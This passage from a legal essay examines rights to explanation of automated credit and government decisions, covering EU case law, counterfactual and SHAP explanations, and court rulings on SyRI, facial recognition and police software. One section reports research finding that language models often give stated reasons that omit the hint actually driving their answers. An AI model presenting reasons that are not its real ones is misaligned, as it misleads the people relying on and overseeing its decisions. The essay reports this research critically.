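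Even under good conditions, human review does not guarantee better decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the humans were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As models improve, accuracy will become a weaker reason to review every decision.

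Human review still serves purposes other than accuracy. A borrower may have a good explanation that no dataset contains, and she may be owed a hearing even if the score is usually right. These reasons support a thorough review when someone contests a decision, by a person who can see the data and reverse the result, rather than having a clerk glance at every file.

Green would shift the burden to the organisation. Before introducing an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using it and produce evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. Banks could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by slipping files with known errors into the clerks' daily work and counting how many the clerks catch. Article 22 does not require any such test, and the AI Act's rule on human oversight does not yet apply to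 credit scoring.

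## What a right to an explanation requires and delivers

A borrower who asks a bank to reconsider a refusal needs to know the reasons for it. If she doesn't know that her score counted a missed payment, she can't point out that she paid on time. The GDPR includes a right to an explanation in its preamble but uses vaguer wording in its articles, and scholars argued for years about whether the right existed.

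### The disputed wording

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to inform people about automated decisions when it collects or obtains their data. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Under all three, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Only recital 71, in the preamble, refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22(3) contains the recital's other safeguards, such as human intervention, but omits the right to an explanation.

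If the articles require only a general description, a bank could comply with a leaflet saying that its software uses income and payment history. Someone like OQ would need an explanation of the decision in her own case to learn that she was refused the loan because of one missed payment.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), which had circulated since 2016. They argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation, and that an adequate explanation would show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for example whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

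Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining how it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so they can only require the general kind. They read Article 15 the same way because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future. The drafting history also supported them, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text and the final compromise left it in the preamble. They concluded that people had only a "right to be informed".

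Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought this distinction made little sense for most models. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who knows how it works and which data it used can work out the decision. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), they argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, above all to contest the decision.

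Wachter and colleagues had the better historical argument, but under their reading people could contest a decision and might never learn the reasons for it. The regulators' guidelines did not settle the matter, because they mention the right to an explanation only once and give no details. Under the guidelines, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) summarises them, a controller should describe the categories of data, how it builds a profile and how it uses the profile to reach a decision about the person.

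### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice answered the main question in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows that winning in court may not get a person a fuller explanation. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the agency that had scored her, to explain how it did so. The agency pleaded trade secrecy before the Federal Administrative Court and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found this insufficient. CK then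 asked the City of Vienna to enforce the court's decision. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK sued again, this time before the Vienna Administrative Court. The judges noticed that the agency's information contradicted the refusal, because the score it had sent her indicated very good credit. They appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least four things:

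- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. In 2022 the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

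The Court ruled on 27 February 2025. It first compared how different language versions express "meaningful". The Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian to "relevant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be both understandable and useful. The main purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision, and they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. Citing recital 71, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. It thus adopted much of Selbst and Powles's argument.

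A controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The agency therefore has to describe what it did with CK's data, not just how credit scoring works in general. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining this.

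A complex formula or an algorithm does not meet this standard by itself, and neither does a detailed account of every computational step, because none of them is concise and intelligible. If a lender sent CK the million weights of a neural network, for instance, it would disclose everything without explaining the decision. But the formula for a simple score can fit in a half-page table showing how many points each factor is worth, and that table might be the best explanation available.

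The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how much CK's result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the judges confirmed that the good score the agency had sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

The judgment is weaker on verification. CK can check her own data under another part of Article 15, but the Court did not require an explanation that she could verify herself. The expert's list of other scores might have let her do that, but it could contain other people's personal data.

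### Who examines the secret

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a state may not decide conflicts between access and secrecy in advance. A company that considers information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The person must still receive some information.

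For example, an authority might let CK learn that her address put her in the lowest of five groups, but keep the boundaries between the groups secret. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the authority or court understanding the model. CK also can't easily dispute a document she hasn't read. EU law on trade secret litigation offers a partial solution by letting judges restrict a document to a small group of people that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

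Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, applied these principles to SCHUFA in October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The types include past defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history. SCHUFA can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. This is a stricter requirement than giving one example of how different data would have changed the result. But the judges also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, so the claimants must rewrite them.

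In Austria, as in Germany, people can demand the explanation only after a harmful decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled this way in the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for information in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. The lower court had considered it sufficient that the score could influence whether a customer was allowed to pay by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in June 2026 because nobody had established whether the company had made such a decision about him, which left the dispute unresolved more than five years after his request.

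This requirement is partly circular. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022, updated since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling) points out that people ask for an explanation partly to discover whether an automated system affected them. Yet they need some evidence that it did before they can get one. The German presumption solves much of this problem by treating a score as the cause of a refusal that soon follows it.

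### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, with a different scope.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Taken on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person decides; similar effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
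| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as a bank |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
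| Start | 2018 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

The most useful difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 still gives a right to an explanation when a clerk is involved in the decision. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* says that an explanation under Article 86 should reveal why the human relied on the system's output, whereas one under the GDPR concerns the system's own logic. The Article 86 explanation may therefore be easier to understand, but it could also be shallow. A bank might explain that its clerk relied heavily on a score of 34 and that the bank normally requires 50. The applicant would then know the system's role and the main element of the decision, but not why her score was 34.

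Courts might demand more, but there is no case law yet. The bank can explain only what it knows, so its explanation depends heavily on the company that built the system. Article 13 of the AI Act requires that company to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documentation that could help companies meet this duty.

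Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also cannot take effect in practice until the AI Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives December 2027 as the date.

For consumer loans, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 fills much of the gap sooner. Since 20 November 2026, member states have had to let consumers demand a clear explanation from the lender whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if the processing is not the sole basis for the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so judges can use the GDPR to work out what lenders must explain. A German borrower can now ask the bank for an explanation without first showing that its clerk merely followed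 the credit score.

### What would have changed the result

About half a year before the GDPR took effect, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give whether or not the law required one. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different result. For example, a loan applicant might learn that she would have received the loan if she had earned €500 more a month. This doesn't require her to understand the model or the company to disclose it.

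A computer can find such a change by solving an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the applicant's real data, *f(x)* her score and *y′* the score she needs. The computer looks for altered data *x′* that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

The first part is large if the altered data miss the target score. The second part measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets how much weight the first part gets relative to the second, and the computer raises λ until the altered data's score is close enough to the target.

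The method divides each change by how much that kind of data typically varies between people, so that euros can be compared with missed payments. The distance *d* is the sum of these scaled changes.

Suppose a lender uses this rule and approves everyone who scores at least 50:

score = 20 + 0.8 × monthly income in hundreds of euros − 6 × missed payments

An applicant who earns €2,500 a month and has missed one payment scores 20 + 20 − 6 = 34, so the lender refuses her. With an income of €4,500 she would score 20 + 36 − 6 = 50. With €3,750 and no missed payment she would score 20 + 30 − 0 = 50. Both explanations are true, and the lender can choose which one to give her.

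Whoever sets the scales influences the explanation, even though the scoring rule stays the same. If income typically varies by €1,000 and missed payments by one, the first change has a distance of 2 and the second has a distance of 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, so the computer picks the first. If missed payments typically vary by two, the second distance falls to 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, and the computer picks the second.

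An applicant can lose a loan because of this. Another applicant, who earns €3,750 and has a missed payment on file by mistake, scores 44. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with an income of €4,500. She might then give up, although correcting the error would bring her to exactly 50. This explanation should fail under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because it omits the lender's use of her payment history. To be safe, lenders should list all the factors and give several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues themselves recommended.

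Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan also point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a change in the data does not always correspond to something a person can do, and that one change can cause others. The first applicant can't undo a payment she really missed, for example. She might earn more by switching jobs, but a lender that also considers time in the current job could then mark her down.

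Neither counterfactual shows whether the rule is fair. Suppose the lender requires only 40 points from people in a richer district. Someone there with one missed payment needs to earn €3,250, while the first applicant needs €4,500. Both of her explanations would still be true, and neither would mention the other district. Answering Goodman and Flaxman's question about minorities requires comparing applicants, but an explanation of one person's result covers only that person. It helps even less in deciding whether agencies should score consumers at all. Janal points out that private credit agencies in France may not collect data about consumers.

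### True, misleading and false explanations

Another common method, used by SHAP, one of the most popular tools, takes the difference between a person's score and an average score and assigns each factor a share of it. If applicants on average earn €3,000 and have missed half a payment, their average score is 41. The first applicant scored seven points less, four because of her income and three because of her missed payment. But if the lender compares her with approved applicants, who earn €5,000 on average and never miss a payment, her income accounts for 20 points and the missed payment for six. Her income then appears far more important, although neither her data nor the rule has changed.

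*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that post-hoc explanations cannot serve the law's purposes when the company and the person have opposing interests, because there is often no single correct explanation and the company can choose one that suits it. This objection is strongest for complex models. If a lender uses a points table, the borrower can recalculate the result and dispute the rule itself.

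According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article, three researchers in Germany have also shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. The example fits this finding, because the shares of four and three points describe how the rule works and would be the same even if the rule predicted repayment very badly.

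A dishonest company can also design a model to mislead the tools used to explain it. SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, test a model by feeding it artificial variations of a person's data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could usually recognise these artificial cases. The models discriminated against real people but gave harmless answers to the artificial cases, so the explanations attributed the decisions to an innocent factor. One test used German credit data and a model that discriminated by gender.

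*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack using counterfactuals. The models looked fair to an auditor, but after a tiny change to the input data, some groups could get a better result with up to 20 times less effort. Both attacks have to be deliberate, and nothing indicates that ordinary lenders use them. But they show that a regulator can't check a model through the company's explanations alone and needs access to the model itself.

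Language models add a new difficulty because they can write a convincing reason for almost anything. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent. Their step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answer on other grounds.

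Models that reason at length before answering were only partly better. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Rates may differ for the newer models that have replaced both. But a bank that uses a language model to assess applications should not treat the model's stated reasons as the procedure "actually applied". It would be safer to calculate the score with a fixed rule and use the language model only to put the result into plain words.

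### Do explanations help people?

Experiments on whether explanations help people have had mixed results. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about simulated loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Astrid Bertrand, James Eagan and Winston Maxwell tested an automated life insurance adviser in *Questioning the Ability of Feature-Based Explanations to Empower Non-Experts in Robo-Advised Financial Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations based on the customer's characteristics did not help participants understand the recommendations or judge when to follow them. Participants who received the explanations through a chatbot-style dialogue trusted the recommendations more, whether or not they understood them.

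Explanations can even hide discrimination from people with legal training. In *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed law students explanations of a bail model that used race and gender. The students were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation replaced race and gender with factors correlated with them.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal experts machine-generated explanations of a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information. A rejected borrower is unlikely to do much better. The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people get wrong decisions reversed, but none of these studies followed real applicants to see whether they did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with recognizing in 2017 that even an accurate account of the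 factors behind a decision is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

### What people receive when they ask

Many people who ask for an explanation never get one. Clive Norris and colleagues sent 184 access requests to organisations in ten European countries for *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017). In about seven out of ten cases, the organisation either did not address automated decisions or did not do so lawfully. These requests predate the GDPR, but the 1995 directive already gave people a right to know the logic behind such decisions.

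The GDPR did not fix the problem quickly. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann contacted the vendors of 225 mobile apps three times between 2015 and 2019. Vendors fulfilled between 15 and 53 percent of the requests, depending on the round, and the rate fell again after the GDPR took effect. These requests for ordinary personal data are much easier to answer than a question about an algorithm.

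In Jacob Dexe and colleagues' study *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), insurance customers in five countries asked 26 companies how they set premiums. The replies varied in quality, and many were incomplete. Dexe and colleagues suspected that differences in how the GDPR's language versions express "meaningful information" might explain part of this. The Court of Justice reconciled those versions three years later, but no comparable study has measured whether replies have improved since then.

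In Germany, Blasek found in 2025 that people received a broad description of how SCHUFA calculated their scores, such as the name of the statistical method, but not which items counted or how much. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) examined consumer complaints from March to May 2026, after SCHUFA had introduced a simpler score with only twelve criteria. Some consumers had asked why their score had dropped and received only general information about the method. One man wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do this only if he paid for an official certificate, and it did not tell him where the wrong information came from. These complaints show that even a simpler score can leave people without an answer, but vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

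Applicants may also ask the wrong company. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) describes an Italian case in which a Poste Italiane employee applied for a loan through a portal. Deutsche Bank was the lender and, according to her complaint, entered the reasons for the refusal in a platform it shared with Poste. A right to an explanation is of little use to an applicant who can't tell which company made the decision and which holds her file. Companies should have to state in the refusal who made the decision and where any score came from, so that applicants don't have to use their first access request to find out.

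## How courts have judged automated systems run by governments

Fundamental rights bind the state, so they apply directly when a welfare office or a police force profiles someone. A benefit claimant can rely on the right itself, whereas a borrower needs the GDPR to make demands of a credit agency. If constitutional law can restrain any automated systems, it should be able to restrain those run by governments.

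Most of the cases depend on the right to private life, which appears in both Article 7 of the EU's Charter and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a Council of Europe treaty that still binds the United Kingdom. A government may interfere with this right only under a law clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. The interference must also be necessary in a democratic society, which means, among other things, that it must be proportionate. The Charter has a similar test.

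### Secret models in welfare offices

The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies could ask the minister for social affairs to combine their files. SyRI gave points for risk indicators, with more for rarer ones, and analysts examined the cases that passed a cut-off. The minister could then send the agencies a "risk report" that marked a person as worth investigating. The agencies could use the report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

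Several civil society groups sued over SyRI, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court held that the law on SyRI violated Article 8 ECHR (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court did not object to the law's purpose. Social security fraud cost at least €153 million by the government's uncontested figures, and the court rejected the argument that the government first had to prove that SyRI was effective.

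The main problem was that the government refused to disclose SyRI's indicators or model, even to the court, saying that people might then adapt their behaviour. It called the model a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. They also could not tell whether SyRI treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. This was a real risk because the government had used SyRI only in areas it regarded as problem districts.

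The judges therefore lacked the facts they needed to measure the burden on people. They counted the missing information against the government, which seems right because only the government had it. The judges also objected that the law allowed 17 broad categories of data and that each agency decided for itself which data a project needed. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

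The government did not appeal, and SyRI lost its legal basis. But the ruling was narrow. The court said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and it left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It also left in place the separate provision that lets the agencies exchange data.

The Spanish government uses a program, BOSCO, to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Errors in its configuration affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a transparency foundation, asked for the source code in 2018, and Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand it over in September 2025. The ruling, *Sentencia 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities. According to Civio (2025), the judges did not accept that national security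 or intellectual property could limit this right absolutely.

Source code is useful for a program like BOSCO because a programmer can compare each rule with the statute it is supposed to apply. An outsider would learn much less from the source code of a machine-learning model, whose behaviour depends on its training data. Civio also took seven years to win its case, and any applicant BOSCO wrongly rejected in 2018 had to pay her electricity bills in the meantime.

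### Facial recognition and clear rules

South Wales Police used a facial recognition system called AFR Locate on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras at public events scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If it found a match, an officer usually reviewed the images before deciding whether to approach the person. The software deleted faces that did not match. The police may have scanned 500,000 faces in total, including that of the civil liberties campaigner Edward Bridges on two occasions.

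Tomlinson (2020) calls *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. The Court of Appeal (2020) found no clear guidance on where the police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. The lists included people merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The lack of guidance left officers too much discretion to comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

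The police had also written a deficient impact assessment, which assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life. They had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence of bias, but British equality law requires public authorities to consider possible discrimination in advance. This part of the ruling is especially valuable because passers-by cannot test the software themselves.

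Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges compared the potentially great benefits of the system with its impact on him, which they considered minor. They rejected the argument that this impact should carry more weight because many other people had experienced the same thing. It is hard to imagine a scheme of brief, automatic scans failing this test, which weighs the benefit to the whole public against a momentary effect on one person.

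South Wales Police accepted the judgment, wrote new rules and started using the technology again in 2022. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy in September 2024, which Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged in court. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the software matched him to a picture of his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

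In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *Thompson and Carlo v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The policy allows the technology only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will appear. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to assess proportionality before every deployment, including the risk of deterring lawful protest. The judges found that these rules corrected the faults identified in *Bridges*.

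The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had neglected their equality duty, so the judges decided neither point. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. One is whether clear rules would have helped Thompson. His brother was on the watchlist, so better criteria for watchlists and locations would not have prevented the mistake, which arose from a wrong match and what the officers did next.

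The open question about proportionality is also becoming more urgent, because the police planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). A court might well accept this ratio if the police were looking for violent offenders, and reject it if most of the arrests were for shoplifting. The judges in *Bridges* never made such a comparison, and in 2026 nobody asked the High Court to make one.

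### Passenger data and self-learning systems

Under an EU directive on passenger name records, airlines send the booking data of passengers flying into or out of the EU to a police unit in each Member State. The units compare the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, argued that this violated the rights to private life and data protection in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter.

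In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but limited the powers under it to what is strictly necessary. Member States may extend the system to flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. They may normally keep the data of passengers on other flights for no more than six months, as Breyer explains in *Court ruling on passenger data*. The units may use only databases of wanted people and objects. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), EDRi regrets that the directive survived at all. The judges nevertheless changed it substantially, as the title of another commentary, *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, suggests.

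The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. If a system revises its own criteria, officials may be unable to tell a passenger why it selected her, and she then has little chance of challenging the selection in court.

This is the closest any of these courts has come to prohibiting a technique, but the wording of the ban may not cover a model that stops learning before it is used. Suppose a police unit trains a model on past cases, has experts review it and then uses it unchanged for a year. The criteria no longer change on their own, so the unit could argue that they are pre-determined. The model might still be too complex for anyone to explain why it flagged a particular passenger. The Court's reasons for the ban count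 against such a model too.

The Court also required an official to check every match individually. It had good reason to, because at least five of every six passengers the automated comparison flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

### The German test for police software

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program made by the American company Palantir, and renamed it hessenDATA. It links police databases with phone records, data from seized mobile phones and messages between police stations. One of these databases covers all proceedings, so victims and witnesses can also appear in the results. By the end of 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police used the program in about 14,000 cases a year.

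In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court applied the right to informational self-determination, which it had derived from the constitution in its 1983 census judgment. The police had already collected the data lawfully, but linking data can reveal things that no single file contains, such as where someone goes and whom she meets. The judges therefore treated the analysis as a new interference that needs its own justification.

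How strong this justification must be depends on the kind and amount of data and on what the software may do with them:

| What the law allows | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Broad data and open-ended methods, which can produce detailed profiles of people | Only if specific facts point to a danger to life, liberty, state security or a similarly weighty interest |
| Limited data and restricted methods | If there is an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or if the analysis protects a particularly weighty interest |
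| Only what officers could also find out by slower manual work, or only the location of dangerous places | If the analysis respects the purpose for which the police hold the data |

An officer investigating a burglary might enter a car's number plate and get a list of every file that mentions it. This is simple matching and needs little justification. Software could also search phone records and case files for anyone whose movements resemble those of earlier burglars, which could lead the police to a nurse who happens to work nights in the same streets. Under the court's test, the police may run this second kind of search only if there is already a concrete sign of serious danger, and burglary alone would hardly be enough.

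The judges considered it particularly serious when software rates how dangerous a person is. They allowed self-learning systems in police work only with special procedural safeguards, because officials may be unable to follow how such a system reached its result or to notice that it discriminates. Legislators can lower the required threshold by narrowing the tool, for example by excluding biometric data or limiting how many automatic steps a search may take before a human must intervene.

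This is the most useful of the judgments for anyone drafting a law, because it turns proportionality into a choice between allowing powerful software only in rare emergencies and allowing more limited software for everyday work. Hesse and Hamburg had wanted to use powerful software routinely. Their laws put few limits on data or methods, yet let the police use the software as a precaution, before any specific danger existed. In Hesse, this provision accounted for 12,000 of the 14,000 cases a year.

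Hamburg's provision became void at once, which changed little because the police there had never used it. Hesse could keep its provision until 30 September 2023, but to use it officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state, and justify each analysis in writing. The judges did not examine how often hessenDATA was wrong. They also left open whether its procedural safeguards were adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

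### The childcare benefits scandal

None of these judgments helped the people a government system harmed most. The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning "risk classification model" to score applications for this benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff did not learn why a score was high.

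One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign parents who live lawfully in the country can qualify too, so their nationality alone is not a sign of fraud. But being foreign raised their risk score, which made an official more likely to check their papers and find a mistake.

A small mistake could then ruin a family. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €10,000, received €9,000 from the state and had to pay the other €1,000 herself. If she could prove that she had paid only €900 of her share, the tax administration would demand the whole €9,000 back. If it also suspected that her mistake was intentional, it would refuse her a reasonable payment plan. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000. Many had lost their savings, jobs or homes.

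Remedies came late, partly because the courts sided with the tax administration. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, approved the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. It later admitted that it had upheld the rule for too long. Parents argued in court about receipts and repayments, but they could not ask a judge to examine the risk model because they knew nothing about it. Some who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the government was slow to respond.

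Journalists, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families eventually exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Compensation was also slow, because officials had to reconstruct tens of thousands of cases from old files.

The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The risk model used nationality, and staff also used it to look for organised fraud. The administration had also kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. In December 2021 the authority fined the administration €2.75 million, or about €69 for each of the 40,000 parents. The fine went from one part of the state to another. In 2022 the authority fined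 the administration another €3.7 million over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

The lawsuit against SyRI succeeded because organisations with lawyers challenged a published statute. The childcare model did far more damage than SyRI, but it had no statute of its own to challenge.

### After the judgments

The courts that intervened mostly did so late. They ruled about three years after the first use of facial recognition in South Wales, four years after Member States had to start collecting passenger data, and six years after SyRI got its legal basis. They asked for clearer rules, more openness or narrower powers, and almost never ruled out a technology. Even when a government dropped a system after a constitutional ruling, as Poland did with its job-centre profiling, the court had objected to the legal basis.

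This restraint is easy to defend, because judges are poorly placed to decide whether a country should use facial recognition but can insist that legislators decide it openly. Governments also respond to court rulings. The Metropolitan Police's policy contains the criteria that were missing in *Bridges*. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that, on the day of the German judgment, Bavaria's interior minister promised to write the judgment's requirements into the law for a new police system. The EU's rules on advance passenger information, adopted in December 2024, cover flights into and out of the EU but only selected flights within it, in line with the ruling on passenger data.

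The British government is now going beyond what its judges required. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government plans to make these changes through the Police Reform Bill. *Bridges* doesn't fully explain the change, because the police had just won in court. The Home Office's *Options assessment* gives a more practical reason: oversight has become confusing, with at least seven bodies involved.

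Critics reply that governments bring the same systems back under new names. SyRI's predecessors date back to 2005, when Dutch officials began comparing the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their reported living situation. After the data protection authority criticised this, investigators moved such comparisons into what they called the "black box", which ran until 2010. SyRI followed in 2014. In 2022, Lighthouse Reports journalists found that officials had continued to use an adapted version in poor neighbourhoods. A newer law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", has been in force since March 2025 and lets partnerships of public bodies and some private companies pool data against fraud and organised crime.

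In Germany, Bavaria's new police system, VeRA, uses the same Palantir software as Hesse's, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. The civil rights organisation GFF filed a constitutional complaint against its use in July 2025. In *Black box Palantir*, GFF objects that the police can analyse data about people who have never been suspected of a crime, without adequate controls or protection against discrimination. In April 2026, GFF criticised drafts that would give federal police forces similar powers and let them pass police data to private companies to train AI (GFF, 2026).

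The German court expressly allowed Hesse to try again with a better law, so a new name does not prove that the government ignored the judgment. The new law must be judged on whether it limits the data and methods or raises the threshold, and it is doubtful that Hesse's reform does either. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) criticises the reform for vague wording and for leaving the methods open, which was one of the main faults of the old law.

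This opinion was written for the Federal Constitutional Court in March 2026, nearly three years after the reform, in a new case against Hesse. The police can use the software while the judges consider the case. Even at half the earlier rate of 14,000 cases a year, the police would have run more than 18,000 analyses between the reform and March 2026, under a law that the court may again find unconstitutional.

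## Whether data protection law can govern general-purpose AI models

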